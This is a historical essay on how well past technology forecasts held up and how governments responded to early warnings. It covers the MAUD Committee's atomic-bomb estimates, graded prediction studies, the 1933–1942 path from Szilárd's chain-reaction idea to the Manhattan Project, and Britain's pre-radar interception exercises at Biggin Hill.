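| | MAUD estimate, 1941 | Outcome | Outcome divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in one bomb | 10 kg | about 51 kg | about 5 |
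| Energy released (equivalent in TNT) | 3.6 kilotons | about 13 kilotons | about 4 |
| Cost of the plant | $20 million | at least $870 million | more than 40 |
| Operating cost per bomb | $1.4 million | about $97 million | about 70 |

The committee's energy estimate was good enough to plan with. Little Boy released almost four times as much energy as the committee had predicted, but it also contained about five times as much uranium-235. The committee had predicted 0.36 kilotons per kilogram, and the bomb released about 0.25. Its estimate of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed was also better than it looks, because Little Boy's designers used more than twice the critical mass.

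The cost estimates were far too low, and the larger bomb explains only part of the error. At the end of the war, the American plants were producing enough uranium for one Little Boy every two months, or roughly 300 kilograms of uranium-235 a year. The committee had assumed 100 kilograms a year, enough for ten bombs of 10 kilograms each. Per kilogram of yearly capacity, the plants still cost about 14 times the estimate. Some of the extra money bought speed. The Americans didn't know which separation method would work, so they built plants for several at once.

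The difference is probably because physicists could calculate the energy from properties of uranium measured in a laboratory, whereas nobody had ever run a separation plant. But even with far more experience, American scientists badly underestimated the energy of a 1954 hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo. They predicted 5 megatons, and it released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing.

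Niels Bohr overestimated the resources needed to build an atomic bomb. In 1939 he said that nobody could make one without turning the United States into "one huge factory". At its peak, the Manhattan Project used about 0.4% of the country's economic output and 0.2% of its workforce.

A 40-fold error in cost can easily reverse a decision. In the worked example above, an unprepared government would lose 100 and full preparation costs 3. If preparation cost 40 times as much, it would come to 120, more than the loss it was meant to prevent. The United States could absorb its overrun because the whole programme cost about as much as nine days of the war. A smaller country that relied on the MAUD figures might well have run out of money before it had a bomb.

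Better foresight would not always have helped the Americans. They found out late that plutonium, their other bomb material, would not work in a simple design and needed a much harder one. Ord suspects they might have abandoned plutonium if they had known this at the start, although it turned out to be the cheaper route.

Both types of atomic bomb were ready within three days of each other, after three years of major spending. This was partly luck, but Ord also credits accurate timetabling and a budget large enough for the project to put more resources into whichever type was falling behind. Forecasters outside a project can't shift its resources, so they have to guess how much other people will spend and how hard they will try.

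### Marking old predictions

Other researchers have graded old lists of predictions. The best-known list comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned forecaster, and Anthony Wiener. It named 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel judge the predictions.

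For *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight experts separately rated each prediction from 1 to 5. Grades of 1 and 2 were for things that had happened, and a 3 meant "not yet". A prediction counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better, and about 45% met that standard. The highest-rated predictions included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. The lowest-rated was human hibernation for months or years, followed by nuclear explosives for mining. Because "not yet" counted as a failure, the roughly 55% that failed include both predictions that were wrong and predictions that were merely early.

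About 80% of the predictions about computers and communication were accurate, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright suggests this was because computing had been improving and getting cheaper for years, so forecasters could extend the trend. But Kay thinks someone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected too much in almost every field and too little in electronics.

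Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their list. Muehlhauser considers other readings but thinks they probably did expect that share to come true. They did considerably worse than people without training, who tend to be right 70 to 80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure of an answer to a fairly hard general knowledge question. A government that took Kahn and Wiener's confidence at face value would have overestimated the chance of a given item arriving in time by roughly a factor of two.

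Military forecasts seem to have done better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assesses 81 predictions for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the predictions in their own fields. They counted a prediction as entirely true if, by 2020, someone in any technologically developed country had a tested working system, had put one on sale or was using one, even experimentally. Entirely true predictions scored one point and partly true ones a fraction of a point. The average score was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information, and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) still puts the accuracy at 76% or better and recommends such forecasts to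 NATO's research managers.

This is encouraging, but it does not mean that a planner in the 1990s could have relied on any one of these authors. Two of the works predicted that combat aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, while another predicted that there would be no laser weapons on ground or air platforms. Both predictions are in the list of 81, and at least one must be wrong. Kott and Perconti also left out statements too vague to judge, and removed qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made". Their most serious omission, as they acknowledge, is that they did not count important technologies that nobody had predicted, so a forecaster could score 0.76 and still have missed a decisive weapon.

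### By a date or on a date

*An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a stricter rule and found a much lower success rate. The event had to happen close to the predicted date, with a margin of 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000, for example, had to come true between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range forecasts did.

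Much of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from the studies' different rules for scoring forecasts. If someone predicted in 1995 that a weapon would exist in 2020 and it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count a success, while Fye and colleagues would count a failure. The first rule mostly tests whether forecasters can tell what is possible within a few decades, and the second tests whether they can predict when it will appear. Fye and colleagues found a similar split between methods, with experts' forecasts coming true most often and forecasts from numerical data best at getting the date right.

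Carie Mullins, who co-wrote the study, later repeated the exercise for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Her *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) covers 761 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, all looking at least ten years ahead. Her team could check 435 of them and, using the same 30% rule, found that about a third had succeeded, including 37% of those about technology. Of Kahn and Wiener's 32 forecasts, 12 succeeded. Forecasts that extended numerical trends did best, at 48%, while those from a 1964 RAND expert panel did much worse, at about one in six.

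This time accuracy didn't fall for longer forecasts. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 34% for ten-year forecasts. The rule may help to explain this, because the allowed error grows with the length of the forecast. A 30-year forecast can be nine years out and still succeed. But the earlier study used the same rule and found a steep fall, so the rule can't be the whole explanation. The later study used different documents, which Open Philanthropy had chosen partly for their rigour.

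Mullins also found that long-range forecasts were about as likely to put an event too early as too late. If a dangerous technology arrives later than forecast, some of a government's preparation may be wasted or out of date, but if it arrives earlier, there may be no response at all. This is a good reason to tie a conditional plan to an observable sign instead of a predicted year.

### How much these scores are worth

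Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study, concluded that he had learned little from it or from any of the others. He gives several reasons in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). One is that many old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1964 forecast predicted "general immunization" by 2000, which could mean a single vaccine against everything or just wide use of ordinary vaccines. Mullins also found that some of the 1964 forecasts seemed to describe things that already existed. For example, the RAND panel expected soldiers to have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the American army had introduced the bazooka in 1942.

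Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, which makes their records hard to judge. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each 90%. A high score may also only mean that the predictions were easy. Mullins reported that every forecasting method she tested beat an uninformed guess, but Muehlhauser was not convinced by how she and her earlier colleagues had defined such a guess. Random guessing is hard to define for a prediction about satellites, for example.

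The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems in a long study of political experts. He gave them precise questions with a fixed set of answers, so he could compare their forecasts with random guesses. But when he published his main results in 2005, few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. Muehlhauser found that the experts' accuracy moved towards chance over five years by less than he had assumed, though people often cite the study as evidence that experts do no better than chance that far ahead.

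In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Holden Karnofsky describes a simpler approach. He asked the firm Arb Research to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who had thought hard about technologies somewhat like AI and whose fame did not come only from having been right. Arb used only their nonfiction (Leech 2022, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*). The verdict was that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Three writers are a very small sample, but choosing them for reasons other than their accuracy at least avoids looking only at famous hits and failures.

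Together, the studies show that people can often name technologies that will exist a few decades later, especially where a trend is already under way. They don't support using any particular percentage as the chance that a new forecast is right, so Kott and Perconti's 0.76 shouldn't be used as the value of p in a decision.

### Sudden jumps

Extending a trend works only while the trend continues, and in 1945 the atomic bomb broke the trend in explosive power per kilogram. Ord notes that plutonium is about two million times as powerful, kilogram for kilogram, as the best earlier explosive. But even excluding the cost of inventing the bomb, each additional plutonium bomb probably cost more than the equivalent amount of TNT, so someone tracking power per dollar would have seen nothing unusual.

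Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts looked for jumps of this kind in just under 40 technological trends. They measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if the world's longest bridge had been getting 5 metres longer each year and a new bridge was 600 metres longer than the trend predicted, the jump would be 120 years. They called a jump large if it was more than 100 years. Ten events clearly qualified, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of 1858. Dozens more were smaller or less certain.

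Ten is a lot for so few trends, but the researchers picked many of them because someone had suggested they might contain a jump. So the study shows that large jumps happen, but not how common they are among technologies in general. The result also depends on the measure, as the figures for explosives show.

People can sometimes foresee a jump in a trend. Frisch and Peierls estimated the power of an atomic bomb five years before anyone exploded one, by reasoning from nuclear physics rather than from the history of explosives. A government that tracked only the trend in explosive power would have had no warning of the jump.

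### What nobody has scored

Most of these studies cover little of what technologies do to society. Kott and Perconti set aside their sources' predictions about how armies would fight, and did not try to judge how much each technology mattered, because that is often impossible to see without a major war. The economic forecasts in Mullins's study come closest to a test, and only 18% of them succeeded. That was the lowest success rate for any subject, although more than half of those forecasts came from scenario exercises, which did relatively badly overall.

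The evidence on how well people have foreseen effects more broadly consists mainly of historians' impressions. In 1968 the American Foreign Policy Association published a book of predictions for 2018, and the historian Jill Lepore reread it in 2018. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) quotes her conclusion that most of the machines people expected had been invented, but that most had led to consequences "wildly different from those anticipated in 1968". This is one reader's judgement of one book, made without a scoring rule, but it fits the pattern of the other studies.

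Some effects are hard to judge even afterwards. Several atomic scientists, including Szilárd, thought the bomb might bring peace by making war too destructive to be worthwhile. In July 1945 Edward Teller suggested that using it once might help, because people would see how terrible it was. Most of his colleagues thought using it would set a precedent for using it again. Ord, writing 77 years later, thinks both effects are probably real but can't say which is stronger.

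Narrower predictions about the bomb were more accurate. In 1940 Frisch and Peierls wrote that no shelters would protect people on a large scale, and that the best response to an enemy's bomb would be to threaten the enemy with another. The first claim followed fairly directly from the size of the explosion, and the second matched how the nuclear powers behaved for decades. Henderson's warning about leaded petrol was similar. People seem to foresee an effect more easily when it follows from a physical mechanism they already understand than when it depends on what millions of people will choose to do.

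Warnings are particularly hard to score. If a government acts on a warning and prevents the harm, the predicted harm does not occur, and anyone who later scores the prediction without knowing that the government acted will count it as a false alarm.

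## From the first warnings to a government programme: the atomic bomb, 1933–1942

Leo Szilárd conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, and the American government fully committed to building an atomic bomb nine years later, in September 1942. The warning about such a weapon went to a navy, a president and two government committees before it reached someone able and willing to act on it. We can date most of the steps from letters and minutes, so we can see fairly precisely where the warning was delayed.

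When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, particles with no electric charge, which may split other nuclei. One split releases far too little energy to matter, and Ord notes that the number of splits has to grow by a factor of more than 10²⁰ before a useful share of the atoms has split. If every split causes two more, 67 doublings are enough. Operators hold this chain reaction steady in a reactor, but in a bomb it has to grow as fast as possible.

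### A warning without a mechanism

People had talked about atomic explosives for 30 years before Szilárd did. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes the chemist Frederick Soddy, who in 1903 called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a suitable detonator. In 1922 the physicist F. W. Aston said that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to drive an ocean liner across the Atlantic and back, but nobody knew how to release it.

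Szilárd thought the neutron might serve as a detonator, but he knew of no element that would respond to it in the right way. In *Reminiscences*, Szilárd (1968) recalled telling the physicists G. P. Thomson and Patrick Blackett about his idea, but neither showed any enthusiasm. Blackett said such a fantastic idea might get funding in Russia, but not in England. Szilárd wanted to hire someone to test all 92 elements one by one, which he thought would cost about £2,000. Chaim Weizmann, a chemist and the leader of the Zionist movement, tried to raise the money but couldn't.

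In March 1934 Szilárd began filing patent applications that described a chain reaction and the critical mass it would need. He thought such a reaction could cause violent explosions, so he wanted the patent kept secret, which in Britain required giving it to the government. The Admiralty took it, and it became a sealed secret in 1936. Fission had not yet been discovered, although Ord calls this a patent on fission. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, suggests in Grace's 2014 *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that Szilárd also hoped the officials who examined the patent would fund his research, but they didn't.

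Wellerstein doesn't blame them, because the patent assumed a nuclear process that nobody knew existed, mixed one good idea with several wrong ones, and had no experimental support. Even Szilárd nearly gave up. On 21 December 1938, in the same month that Hahn discovered fission, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. Five weeks later he sent a telegram cancelling the letter.

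### The attempt at secrecy

Szilárd heard about fission in January 1939 from Eugene Wigner, a fellow Hungarian physicist at Princeton, and saw that it might be the process he had been looking for. If fission released neutrons, he wanted to hide the fact from Germany. The two people most likely to think of this possibility were Enrico Fermi, by then at Columbia University in New York, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. Before Szilárd could reach either of them, he spent a week or more in bed with a fever. Meanwhile, Fermi discussed the possibility at a private meeting in Washington.

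Fermi answered the request for secrecy with "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, with a chance of about 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it is the chance of dying. In Szilárd's account, he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. The earlier worked example also set p at 10%, which was high enough to make waiting the worst choice.

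On 2 February 1939 Szilárd wrote to Joliot-Curie, suggesting that physicists in Britain, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if fission turned out to release neutrons. He then borrowed $2,000 from an inventor he knew and rented a gram of radium. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in a single afternoon. Szilárd's and Fermi's groups both sent papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the journal to delay publication. On 18 March Joliot-Curie's team published the same discovery in *Nature*.

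Szilárd still wanted to withhold publication. He argued that the French would eventually have to agree to do the same, because the Americans would know the French results without revealing their own. George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, decided to publish after Rabi reported that a physicist in Illinois already knew about the work. Szilárd had told that physicist himself, under a promise of secrecy.

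On 22 April the French team published a count of 3.5 neutrons per fission. The accepted figure today is about 2.5, but either is enough for a chain reaction. A week later the *New York Times* ran an article on the possibility of huge fission explosions. On the same day German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a project in the war office followed at once. Ord points out that Fermi and Joliot-Curie had a personal interest in publishing discoveries they had worked hard for. Niels Bohr objected to secrecy on principle, because he believed science should be open and rise above national disputes.

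Secrecy worked better in 1940. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons. Fermi measured how well graphite does this but, under pressure from Szilárd and Pegram, didn't publish the figure. Szilárd also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a letter on what would later be called plutonium. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly, so they depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord thinks Fermi's silence probably caused this dependence, but Soviet physicists published correct measurements in the *Physical Review* that same year, and the Germans don't seem to have noticed. The silence also alerted Soviet scientists, who saw that well-known American names had vanished from the journals and guessed the reason.

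### A letter to the president

The physicists first approached the American government in the spring of 1939, when Fermi cautiously explained the matter to a navy committee, but nothing came of it. In July Szilárd asked the navy for research money, and an adviser replied that it had almost no way to support such work.

Szilard and Wigner then went to see Albert Einstein to ask him to warn Belgium against selling uranium from the Congo to Germany. Alexander Sachs, an economist with connections to the White House, advised writing to President Roosevelt instead and offered to deliver the letter. Einstein signed it on 2 August 1939, but Sachs didn't get it to Roosevelt until October. Roosevelt set up the Uranium Committee in response, and it met on 21 October, 80 days after Einstein signed the letter. Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, chaired the committee, which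 included one army officer and one navy officer.

Szilárd had meant to ask only for the government's approval. When the army's representative, Colonel Adamson, asked how much money he needed, Szilárd said about $2,000 for graphite, or perhaps $6,000 including the experiments that would follow. Adamson said that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that in any case morale won wars. Wigner replied that if so, perhaps the army's budget could be cut, and Adamson promised the $2,000.

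The $6,000 arrived in the spring of 1940. According to Szilárd, nobody in the United States had run an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium since the previous June. In the meantime he had sent the *Physical Review* a paper on a uranium and graphite reactor, and used the threat of publishing it to get the committee to meet again in April. In June Briggs called together a group of scientific advisers and told them at the start that the group would dissolve after the meeting. They were discussing spending about half a million dollars. Briggs feared that if the work failed, Congress would ask why the government had listened to people who were not American citizens of long standing.

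Szilárd says this stopped the work for six months. That August, army intelligence reported that Fermi was "undoubtedly a Fascist" and that Szilárd was very pro-German, and advised against employing either on secret work. The New York Review of Books points out that Fermi was no fascist and that Szilárd was terrified of the Germans. In November 1940 Columbia finally had a $40,000 contract.

Secrecy had by now become an obstacle too. Harold Urey, who was studying how to separate uranium-235, had orders not to discuss with Fermi and Szilárd whether anyone could make it in quantity. Szilárd believed this was why no American physicist told the government that a bomb was feasible. Ord's more technical explanation is that for two years the Americans considered only slow neutrons, which uranium absorbs more readily. They were judging a design that could not work, because a slow-neutron bomb would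 blow itself apart before much of the uranium had split.

Szilárd is often cited as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology years ahead and successfully reduced the risk. In her 2015 study, *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*, Katja Grace asked whether that is true, drawing on primary documents, published histories and interviews. MIRI, the research institute that published the study, lists her conclusions in *New report* and says that nobody had separately vetted them.

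Grace found that Szilárd had been right about several important points, including that a chain reaction was possible and that a bomb could be thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. His patent neither hid the idea nor interested the military. His secrecy campaign probably slowed the German project on balance, though this may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for other reasons. The letter alerted Roosevelt and led to the Uranium Committee, but the committee does not appear to have caused the American programme to speed up later. Grace also concluded that the secrecy effort largely ended when Joliot-Curie published. That seems too harsh, since Szilárd's successes in keeping graphite and plutonium research secret came a year later.

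### The British report

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls explained how an atomic bomb could work (Frisch and Peierls, 1940, *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*). In the part of their memorandum meant for officials, they compared the explosion to that of 1,000 tons of dynamite and predicted that it would probably destroy the centre of a big city. In the technical part, they described a possibility they thought earlier discussions had overlooked, a bomb that used nearly pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons. Their estimate of a small critical mass depended on both.

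Frisch and Peierls gave the memorandum to Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain. He sent it to Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's committee on the science of air warfare, and Tizard asked G. P. Thomson to convene what became the MAUD Committee. Ptak (2008) dates its first meeting to 10 April 1940, no more than about six weeks after the memorandum. As refugees, Frisch and Peierls could not join the committee, but Thomson made them consultants, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*.

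Thomson and Blackett, the two men Szilárd had failed to interest a few years earlier, both sat on the committee. By then Britain was at war, fission had been discovered, and they had a specific design to consider.

The committee approved its report on 15 July 1941, after 15 months. AIP's *Report by MAUD Committee on the use of uranium for a bomb* lists the report's topics, including the size of the bomb, the damage it would do, the plant that would separate the uranium, and the cost. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, the committee thought a bomb could be ready in about two years and that an existing aircraft could carry it.

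Britain sent the report to Washington, where Briggs filed it and didn't show it to his scientists. Oliphant flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He told the Californian physicist Ernest Lawrence about the British results, and both men pressed the case in Washington. Ord puts Briggs's delay at five months, but that doesn't fit his other dates. He says Soviet intelligence had a summary of the report in September 1941, at about the same time as the American scientists or slightly before them, which would make the delay roughly two months.

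Briggs did not keep the findings from everyone. American scientists had been in touch with the MAUD Committee since the autumn of 1940. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says that Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of American wartime research, received a draft of the committee's report through his own London office within days of 11 July 1941. Bush therefore had the British argument before Oliphant arrived, but Wellerstein credits Oliphant with convincing him of it. Bush then took control of fission research from Briggs's committee and brought the report to Roosevelt.

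In late 1942 Bush asked for a full production programme, which he thought would cost $400 million. Ord dates the start of major commitment to September of that year, when General Leslie Groves took charge and the project received the priority rating AA-1. This was 14 months after the MAUD Committee approved its report. The report sat in Briggs's filing cabinet for about two of those months, so most of the delay came after the right people had heard the argument.

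The American government spent $15 million on the bomb in the three years before September 1942 and $1.8 billion in the three years after, about 120 times as much. The first use of a bomb came just under three years after Groves's appointment, so the period of low spending had lasted as long as the work it delayed.

### Five governments and one idea

All five major powers in the war looked into atomic bombs. Ord calls this something of a natural experiment, because each government faced the same physics in different circumstances. The table draws on his account, except that Wellerstein is the source for Britain's conclusion that it couldn't build the bomb on its own.

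| Country | Government support | What held the work back |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Secret war office project from April 1939, never a full programme | Wrong measurement of graphite; apparently no fast-neutron design; many leading physicists had emigrated |
| Britain | Moderate from 1940 | The committee judged the project too hard for Britain |
| United States | Minor from October 1939, major from September 1942 | No fast-neutron design until the British supplied one |
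| Japan | Moderate from 1941, with about 100 researchers | Shortage of uranium |
| Soviet Union | Official programme from 1939, cut back in 1941, about 50 people in 1943 | German invasion; shortage of uranium; a belief that reactors needed enriched uranium |

An early start was not enough to produce a bomb. Germany had a secret project six months before the Uranium Committee first met, and the Soviet Union had an official programme in the same year. In 1940 the United States gave the work less support than Britain or Germany did, yet it was the only country to finish a bomb during the war.

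The closest comparison is between the United States and the Soviet Union, which received much the same information at much the same time. John Cairncross, a Soviet spy who was private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941. Within a year the Americans had given the bomb top priority. The Soviet government, which was fighting an invasion and had just cut its programme back, took until 1943 to assemble about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. Unlike the United States, it had no people or factories to spare. It also had less reason to trust the information, because its spies' reports were sometimes unreliable.

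A shortage of money doesn't explain Germany's failure to build an atomic bomb, because its government spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. In April 1942 German physicists built an experimental reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. Werner Heisenberg, one of the leading German physicists, realised after the war that this had been the moment to ask for a much larger programme. He and his colleagues didn't ask, an accident then damaged the reactor, and the government gave the work a lower priority.

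Five cases from one war can't isolate a single cause, and they weren't independent. Britain gave its findings to the United States, and the Soviet Union stole from both. The cases are more useful for ruling out simple explanations, such as the idea that the country with the earliest warning will act first.

### What persuaded officials

A feasible bomb design made the most consistent difference to whether governments supported the work. Without one, Szilárd got nothing from the British government for five years. Evidence of a chain reaction was enough to get him $6,000. Britain set up a committee within weeks of seeing a design for a bomb that an aircraft could carry, and the United States began a full programme once the design had convinced Bush. Germany apparently never had such a design and never committed to a full programme. But a design was not sufficient, since the Soviets worked out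 independently that a bomb needed fast neutrons and still had no large programme during the war.

The amount requested made surprisingly little difference to whether a request succeeded. Five days before the Uranium Committee met, Szilárd asked the Union Carbon and Carbide Company to lend him $2,000 worth of graphite, which he would have returned undamaged. The director of research asked what the practical applications were. Szilárd said it was too early to tell, and the company refused. In 1940 Briggs was nervous about spending half a million dollars. Two years later Bush asked for 800 times as much, but, unlike Szilárd, he could say what the money would buy and roughly when. His estimate was about a fifth of the final cost, and the MAUD Committee's had been lower still, so nobody knows whether Roosevelt would have agreed to the true figure.

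Fear of a rival strongly motivated the scientists. Frisch later said that he and Peierls went ahead because some German scientists had very probably had the same idea. That fear was mostly mistaken, but it was reasonable at the time. It had much less effect on American officials, who had known about the German danger since 1939 but spent little for three years. The United States entered the war in December 1941, between Oliphant's visit and Groves's appointment, and this must have made a large weapons project easier to approve. It isn't possible to say how much of the change in 1942 was due to the war and how much to the British design.

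Persistent messengers had mixed success. Szilárd was probably the most persistent, and Ord gives him the largest role in first getting the American government involved, but by Szilárd's own account the work kept stalling. He was a foreigner with no secure job, asking for money to find out whether something was possible. Oliphant was also a foreigner, but he came from an allied government's programme with a finished report, and he spoke to people who could get a decision. Frisch and Peierls did not need to persist once Oliphant had passed on their memorandum. The lack of a messenger may have been decisive only in Germany, where physicists had a promising result but never used it to ask for more.

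Many scientists never tried to warn anyone. Badash and colleagues find that in 1939 it was common knowledge that fission might lead to a bomb, but few people thought hard about the consequences. Most nuclear physicists assumed that if anyone ever built one, the next generation would do it.

### Disputed counterfactuals

Popular accounts still give Einstein's letter a prominent place. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* says that it "eventually led to" the Manhattan Project, and *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies* (Glaser, 2025) lists it first among the early interventions by scientists. Wellerstein doubts that the letter did much, if anything, to change when the bomb was built. Sachs already knew about fission and was steering Roosevelt towards it, the navy was looking into it, and the real push came from Britain. He thinks another part of the government would have set up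 something similar by 1940 if the Uranium Committee had never existed.

He admits that this is speculative, and that the committee may have kept useful scientists from drifting into other war work. He told Grace that serious historians wouldn't find his account very controversial, though his interpretations are stronger than most. He thinks Bush mattered most in getting the Manhattan Project started, because only Bush had both the power and the will to turn a small investigation into a production programme. Ord's list of influential people groups Bush with Briggs as someone who blocked faster progress. Both descriptions could be right if Bush held the work back until he believed in the design and then pushed it hard.

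Joliot-Curie's decision to publish is another disputed turning point. Grace concluded that it caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes, and the German meeting a week after his second paper is consistent with that. But Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each thought of a chain reaction within about a week of hearing about fission. Physicists elsewhere could have done the same without reading *Nature*, so withholding the papers might have gained the Allies only a few months.

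It is even harder to say what would have happened if Weizmann had raised the £2,000 in 1934. Szilárd's test of every element would have reached uranium, and might have revealed fission several years early. Wellerstein isn't convinced, because Szilárd was not an especially good experimenter, and Fermi's team bombarded uranium with neutrons and missed fission. Physics World reports that Szilárd was later glad he hadn't carried out the search in Britain, because an early discovery might have led to Germany building the bomb first.

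## Making working plans before the technology is understood: radar and the bomb

Britain planned how to use radar before the technology was ready, and had already fought a battle using those plans when the American government committed itself to the atomic bomb in September 1942. In 1936 the Royal Air Force (RAF) began practising how to guide fighters by radar, which locates aircraft by bouncing radio waves off them, before it had a working chain of radar stations. From late 1943 the Americans similarly adapted aircraft and trained crews for the atomic bomb, long before anyone had exploded one. Both plans worked, but the American plan covered only how to deliver the bomb, and very few people in government had thought hard about what would happen afterwards.

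### British air defence before radar

Derek Wood, a historian of the Battle of Britain, said in a 1990 talk that many people in Britain in the 1930s believed the bomber would always get through (published in *The Battle Re-Thought*, Probert and Cox 1991). Britain already had a way of tracking raiders, which Major General E. B. Ashmore had set up after German bombers attacked London in 1917. His reporting system used gridded maps, counters to mark aircraft and fixed timings. He later founded the Observer Corps, whose members watched for aircraft and telephoned in what they saw. *Information and the Air Defence Revolution, 1917–40* (2007) traces Britain's later air defence back to these years and attributes its success to the way the RAF turned many unreliable reports into useful directions for fighters.

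The old system could not detect aircraft far enough away. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) records that in 1928 an official committee thought listening for engines was the only method with any hope of success. Wood called the army's sound locators useless because a flock of birds could drown out everything else.

Late in 1934 the Air Ministry set up a committee to find out whether recent science could do better. Henry Tizard, the rector of Imperial College in London, chaired it. Its members included Patrick Blackett, who had shown no enthusiasm when Szilárd told him about the chain reaction. The ministry also consulted Robert Watson-Watt, who used radio waves to study the upper atmosphere and thought they might reveal aircraft too. In February 1935 he and a colleague drove a van to a site near the BBC's transmitters at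 Daventry. Using poles, wires and a receiver, they picked up radio waves reflected from a passing aircraft (Bawdsey Radar, 2024). The test showed that detection was possible, but it did not give the aircraft's distance, direction or height, let alone show what an air force could do with that information.

The Treasury allowed £12,300 for the first year of development. Scientists started work on the Suffolk coast in May, and by the end of July they could detect aircraft up to 39 miles away. DeGering's *Radar Contact* says the full chain of stations eventually took four years and cost £10 million, about 800 times the first year's budget. In September 1936 the RAF planned an exercise in which five radar stations would report approaching bombers, but only one was ready in time. Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* calls the result nearly disastrous.

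### The Biggin Hill exercises

Without waiting for the other stations, Tizard got the RAF's approval on 13 July 1936 for experiments to find out how long a fighter would need to intercept a bomber if the defenders learned its approximate position when it was ten minutes from the coast. The exercises began on 5 August at Biggin Hill, a fighter station in Kent, with a small team of RAF officers and one scientific officer, B. G. Dickins.

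Real bombers flew towards the defended area, and the operations room received reports of their positions like those radar would later provide. Two navigation officers used the reports to work out a course for the fighters, allowing for the wind and the speed of both sides, and the pilots received it by radio. When new reports showed that the bombers had turned, the navigators worked out a new course.

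They needed a quick method, and Tizard supplied one based on the straight line between the bomber and the fighter. If the bomber's course makes an angle of 60 degrees with that line, the fighter flies at 60 degrees to it from the other end, on the same side. The two courses and the line form a triangle with two equal sides, so aircraft flying at the same speed reach the meeting point together, and a faster fighter gets there first. If they start 40 miles apart, each has to fly 40 miles, which takes 12 minutes at 200 miles an hour. A controller could judge the angle by eye in a few seconds.

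In the first trials, the bombers flew straight from a known starting point at an agreed height, and 26 of 28 interceptions succeeded. Campbell reports these results in *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’*, an article about the part her father, Sholto Douglas, played in arranging the experiments. In later trials the bombers could change course, and eventually height and speed as well. The fighters then needed frequent redirection, and some missed altogether. Tizard noted in September that errors grew with the length of the chase and the number of turns. But the crews improved with practice, and by April 1937 the navigators brought fighters within three miles of a bomber in 17 of 20 trials, even when it was changing height, speed and course.

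Three miles was probably close enough for a pilot to find a bomber by eye on a clear day. An aircraft flying at 200 miles an hour covers that distance in 54 seconds, so a report that was a minute old could use up the whole margin. Before it had any radar reports to send, the RAF had learned from the exercises how fast its telephones, plotting tables and radios had to be.

The experimenters had no radar until April 1937, and the first inland station that could help them was not due to begin operating until July. The exercises therefore gave the RAF a head start of nearly a year. They shortened the preparation time in the earlier inequality by letting controllers learn their work while engineers were still building the stations.

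### What changed by 1940

Real radar reports were much messier than the exercises had assumed. Wood describes the early plots as looking like a spider's web, with tracks going in all directions. A team at Bawdsey, the radar research station, developed a filter room, where staff compared reports from neighbouring stations and removed false tracks. The team also found that RAF operators with six months' practice read the equipment better than the scientists did. In November 1938, the RAF moved the filtering work to the headquarters of Fighter Command, then led by Hugh Dowding.

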